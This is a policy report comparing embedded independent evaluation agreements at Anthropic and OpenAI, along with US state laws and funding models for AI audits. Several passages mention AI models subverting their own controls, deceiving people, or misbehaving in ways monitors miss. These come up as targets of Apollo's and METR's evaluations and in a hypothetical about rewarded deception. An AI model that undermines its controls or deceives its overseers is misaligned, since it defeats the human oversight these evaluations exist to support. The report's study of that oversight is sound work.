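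Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share this information, after internal approval, when the issue is important enough.

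METR also keeps the team separate from its other researchers, so even those who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means some of the people best qualified to criticise the team's reasoning can't see the evidence.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or negotiate what the examiners may see.

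The right to publish without a veto is a big improvement, but even redactions limited to narrow categories can remove the most important evidence. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and readers would need many of those details to check a claim about how quickly its research is speeding up. METR's autumn investigation of that question had this problem.

Most of Anthropic's evaluators have weaker rights than METR. The company is developing three tiers:

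| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | About the same as tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

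It makes sense to give a new evaluator limited access and extend it as trust grows. It is harder to see why the evaluators who learn the fewest secrets should need permission to publish. The requirement is partly justified in biology, where a careless report could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could redact the dangerous passages instead. As things stand, a favourable report from tier 1 deserves less weight than the same report from tier 3, even if the evaluators are equally good.

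According to Clubic's report on the announcement, Anthropic also says a good evaluator must have expertise, deep access, freedom to publish, and independence, which means owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't meet the independence requirement, because Anthropic pays it directly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different subject.

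Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. It will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, one on the training claim and one on the other three.

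METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can choose what to prioritise within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

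Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has an unusual conflict of interest when assessing OpenAI.

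Goodfire's terms are too vague to compare in detail. The table compares the other three agreements with the summer pilot and Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| Term | Summer pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Two people, three weeks | Six people; no end date reported | Six people, four months | Not reported | Team size not reported; six weeks from early December |
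| Systems seen | Monitoring system, internal code, documentation | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with set exclusions | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to agreed claims | Checkpoints, test and training records, and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
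| Payment | None to METR | None to METR | Not reported; Apollo usually charges a market rate | None to METR | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Grounds for redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, and say whether they are justified | Yes, and explain their effect | Not reported | Yes, if they meaningfully affect its conclusions |
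| Results on unreleased models | Only a general summary of the whole pilot | No ban reported | No ban reported | Not reported | Not publishable |
| Appeal | Not reported | Public objection | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

Transluce's agreement allows redaction on the broadest grounds. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove almost any of the evidence. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

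OpenAI has promised not to redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. The promise is good but hard to enforce, because a fact can be both confidential and unfavourable. For example, if a training record shows that OpenAI accidentally rewarded a model for deceiving people, the company can truthfully describe the record as confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions probably protects readers more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the pilot.

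The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide the most important findings. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise in the models a company uses internally. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If OpenAI decides that a model is too dangerous to release, as it did with the next version of Astra this autumn, Transluce can't tell the public what it found in it.

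Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing, although Transluce describes it as independent. It may well act on the findings, but the public won't be able to compare its decisions with the evidence.

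### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo's agreement has one more condition on publication, called attestation. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

Suppose an employee mentions that someone turned off a monitor for a week. Apollo would look for a gap in the monitoring records, and if it found one, it could report it, subject to the usual redactions. If it couldn't see those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the employee had said.

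Such a rule is useful because employees can be mistaken or only partly informed, and a company is more likely to check a statement carefully before confirming it formally. For example, Anthropic's first answer to METR about Claude Opus 4's training proved inaccurate when the company looked into it. Formal confirmation also makes the company responsible if the statement is false.

But the rule lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of a report by declining to confirm it. Asking OpenAI for an attestation may also expose the employee who was the source. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo can talk to, so if only a few of them knew about the monitor, the company could easily guess who had mentioned it. After the October dismissals, some employees may decide not to take that risk.

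Apollo could reduce the first problem by publishing how many attestations it asked for and how many OpenAI declined. One refusal out of 30 might only mean that an employee was wrong, but 15 would be a reason to distrust the rest of the account. OpenAI could help by replying to every request by a fixed deadline and giving a reason for each refusal.

### How far this falls short of the pledge

Critics quickly pointed out that these agreements don't give assessors what Altman had promised in September. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI picked credible assessors without being forced to, but notes that the company's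 announcement mentioned the White House Accord and not Altman's stronger pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will discourage the people with the most worrying things to say. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

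OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that some investigations need sustained work on site, while others can rely on released models or public documents.

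The lack of standards is a weak excuse for OpenAI's limits on publication and contact with staff. Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier, so OpenAI had an example to follow. It could have let evaluators talk openly with its employees even while keeping each assessment narrow.

OpenAI has a better case on scope. Six people with access to a whole company could spend months deciding what to look at, whereas Apollo has four specific claims to test. Evaluators are also short of staff, and the six people at Anthropic are already more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff. OpenAI's four assessors use different methods, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. But each covers a different subject, so if Apollo misses evidence of subversion in the records it examines, nobody else may be looking for it.

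The terms differ so much that readers will need to know which ones applied to each report before comparing them. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Its pilot runs until about mid-January 2027, so its report is unlikely to appear before then.

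## How can evaluation be required and paid for without the developer's control?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who are embedded with them. If evaluation is to continue when a developer would rather avoid it, someone else has to decide whether it takes place, who does it, how much the evaluator is paid, and which standard applies. Developers now mostly make these decisions themselves. Taking only one of them away may achieve little. For example, a company that must hire an evaluator but can choose which one has a reason to look for a lenient one.

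### What the new laws change

Illinois was the first American state to require yearly independent audits of developers of the most capable models. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois SB 315's audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with the act and to assess its internal controls (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must send it to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version.

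The developer still picks the auditor and agrees the fee, within rules on expertise and conflicts of interest. It also has some say over the standard, because the act requires each company to write and follow its own safety framework, including thresholds for catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore be checking a company against a lenient standard that the company set for itself. Polluting plants in Gujarat also had compulsory audits by firms they chose and paid, and many of those audits were inaccurate.

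A yearly audit can't examine every model in time. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). About six would appear between audits, so auditors in Illinois will mostly have to judge a company's procedures.

Two California laws followed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are evaluators that a government has licensed or designated as competent. By January 2028 a state agency must work out who qualifies and how to suspend IVOs that fall short. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.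 Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods for the agency to consider.

From 2029, AB 1405 will let only registered auditors check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. It bars auditors from assessing their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier draft also imposed a 12-month cooling-off period after the audit, which the final law unfortunately omits.

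SB 813 also changed before it passed, probably for the better. Under a 2025 draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing it showed otherwise. That would have encouraged developers to get certified, but also to seek the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

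Connecticut's pilot scheme, passed in May 2026, kept a legal reward for verification. The state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Taking part is voluntary, but Kalkar and colleagues report that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further than Illinois. Very large developers would need an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce, and CAISI, the department's evaluation institute, would develop standards. The bill had not become law as of October.

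Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists situations in which a developer needs an independent assessment. The code binds only the companies that choose to sign it. The White House Accord, in which six companies promised in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is also voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues regard this as self-regulation, in which companies still choose and pay their own evaluators.

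| Rule | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Whose standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Developer | The act, including the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer | Developer may, at market rates | The IVO's methods, under state criteria |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Developer | Developer may, at a reasonable rate | Recognised industry standards, where they exist |
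| Connecticut pilot | No | State approves up to five IVOs | Not reported | The state's |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Yes, every six months | Commerce Department licenses the IVOs | Not reported | CAISI would develop it |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Developer | Developer | Not reported |

None of the state laws assigns an evaluator to a developer, although random assignment was one of several changes that together made Gujarat's audits more accurate. A law that changed who chooses the evaluator would probably also have to change how payment reaches the evaluator.

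### Where the money could come from

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. Companies would pay fees into it, scaled to the work their models require. An administrator that neither developers nor IVOs help govern would choose and pay the evaluator. To win the work, an IVO would submit a plan setting out its question, methods and the access it needs. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. The developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

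The evaluator would earn the same fee whether it found many failures or none. More importantly, its next job would depend on the administrator instead of the developer. Suppose one evaluator finds serious faults in 30% of models and another finds them in 10% of similar ones. If developers choose, most will hire the second, and the first will have to soften its reports or close. If the administrator splits the work evenly, 20% of models will get a bad report and both evaluators will stay in business, even if fees are unchanged.

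The administrator would reserve some money to repeat evaluations and investigate incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that work. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it would pay for checks on the evaluators, like the back-checks in Gujarat.

The precedents support only parts of this design. American companies have to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still hire their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and they can't take an application to a more lenient American agency.

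Koivula and Tlaie's plan could start without a new law. They model it on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of an association founded by more than 20 entrepreneurs after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. AI companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even one company's payment could support an evaluator about the size of METR in 2024.

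A company can stop paying if it dislikes the results. Meta partly addressed this problem when it set up its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. It put $130 million into a trust and can't take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee, because a developer that rents its computing power could owe much less than a rival that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous.

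| Design | Path of the money | Where someone could gain improper influence |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | Developers to administrator to evaluator | The committee that assigns work, or the body that approves the fees |
| Voluntary pool | Developers to nonprofit fund to evaluator | Contributors who threaten to leave |
| Public institute | Taxpayers to government to institute | Politicians who set its budget and priorities |
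| Insurance | Developer's premium to insurer to evaluator | Insurers who accept weak evaluations to win customers |
| Philanthropy | Donors to evaluator | Donors with investments or strong views about AI |

Under a compulsory levy, developers could turn their pressure on the administrator, lobbying for a small budget or sympathetic committee members. The field is so small that many qualified candidates have ties to AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest published rules, fixed terms, and a ban on companies and applicant IVOs voting on awards. These precautions are sensible, but a captured committee would do more harm than a captured evaluator because it would affect every evaluation it assigned, not just one evaluator's reports. Some members of Kalkar's team also work at organisations that evaluate AI and might one day compete for the fund's money.

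Public institutes don't need fees from developers. However, a new government can change their priorities, and public-sector pay makes it hard for them to compete with AI companies for staff. To test an unreleased model, they also need either the developer's cooperation or the legal power to require access.

Insurers have reason to want accurate evaluations, since they lose money if a policyholder turns out to be more dangerous than it looked. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer discounts to developers with credible outside assessments. But an insurer mainly cares about the losses it has to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer gains little from learning whether an accident would cost $5 billion or $50 billion. Developers also have little reason to buy cover unless the law clearly makes them liable for the harm their models do, so Koivula and Tlaie think this approach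 depends on better liability laws.

### How much confidence an audit justifies

A law can require an audit without specifying how thorough it must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, so a high level doesn't mean that a model is safe.

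At AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of current practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims, and examines risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

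AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at these levels would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

By these descriptions, SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1, since SecureBio had to trust OpenAI that it was testing the right checkpoint. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because its six staff can question employees and study the company's practices as well as its models. No evaluation so far seems close to AAL-4. A developer that holds all the records can leave some out, and an evaluator may be unable to tell.

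Lawmakers could require every audit report to state its level, which would make it harder for a company to present a week of interviews as equivalent to a long investigation. They could also adopt Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A change to a model or its software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days, and an Illinois company's latest audit may be nearly a year old.

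Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that could do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The case for requiring more audits therefore deserves some extra scrutiny, though the levels are still just as useful as a description.

### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Nobody yet knows how to certify that a highly capable model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute took that view in its first year, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators still lack reliable methods for some questions. This is a strong reason not to require a certificate of safety, but it does little to justify letting developers avoid evaluation, because an auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its incident reports match its records.

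Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as the methods improve. They would also let an evaluator conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. The law would then have to specify what follows from such a conclusion, because if the developer can release the model anyway, the finding may do no more than embarrass it.

Official licences can also make weak evaluators look trustworthy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had government designation, but a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would add to this danger by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, leaving people harmed by an evaluator's carelessness with little recourse against it.

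Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing each IVO only for particular kinds of work, reviewing a random selection of its evaluations, and withdrawing the licence if serious faults continue. They also suggest giving evaluators simulated cases without telling them which ones are simulated. For AI, examiners could use auditing games, which would test competence far better than a list of qualifications, even though the behaviours to be found are planted.

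A mandate can also limit evaluation to what the rules list. *Frontier AI Auditing* and the IVO paper warn about audits becoming checklists. The Illinois law and the federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants wouldn't meet that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluations to cover such everyday harms too, and to examine AI products where people use them.

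A longer list would cover more known harms, but it can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. Kalkar and colleagues therefore allow evaluators to explore beyond their approved plans, as long as they report those results separately. It would also be wise to keep some evaluators outside the compulsory system. METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report* itself, and a committee that pays only for approved plans might have rejected it. Donors could keep funding such work, but the evaluators would still need the companies' permission to see inside unless the law gave them access too.
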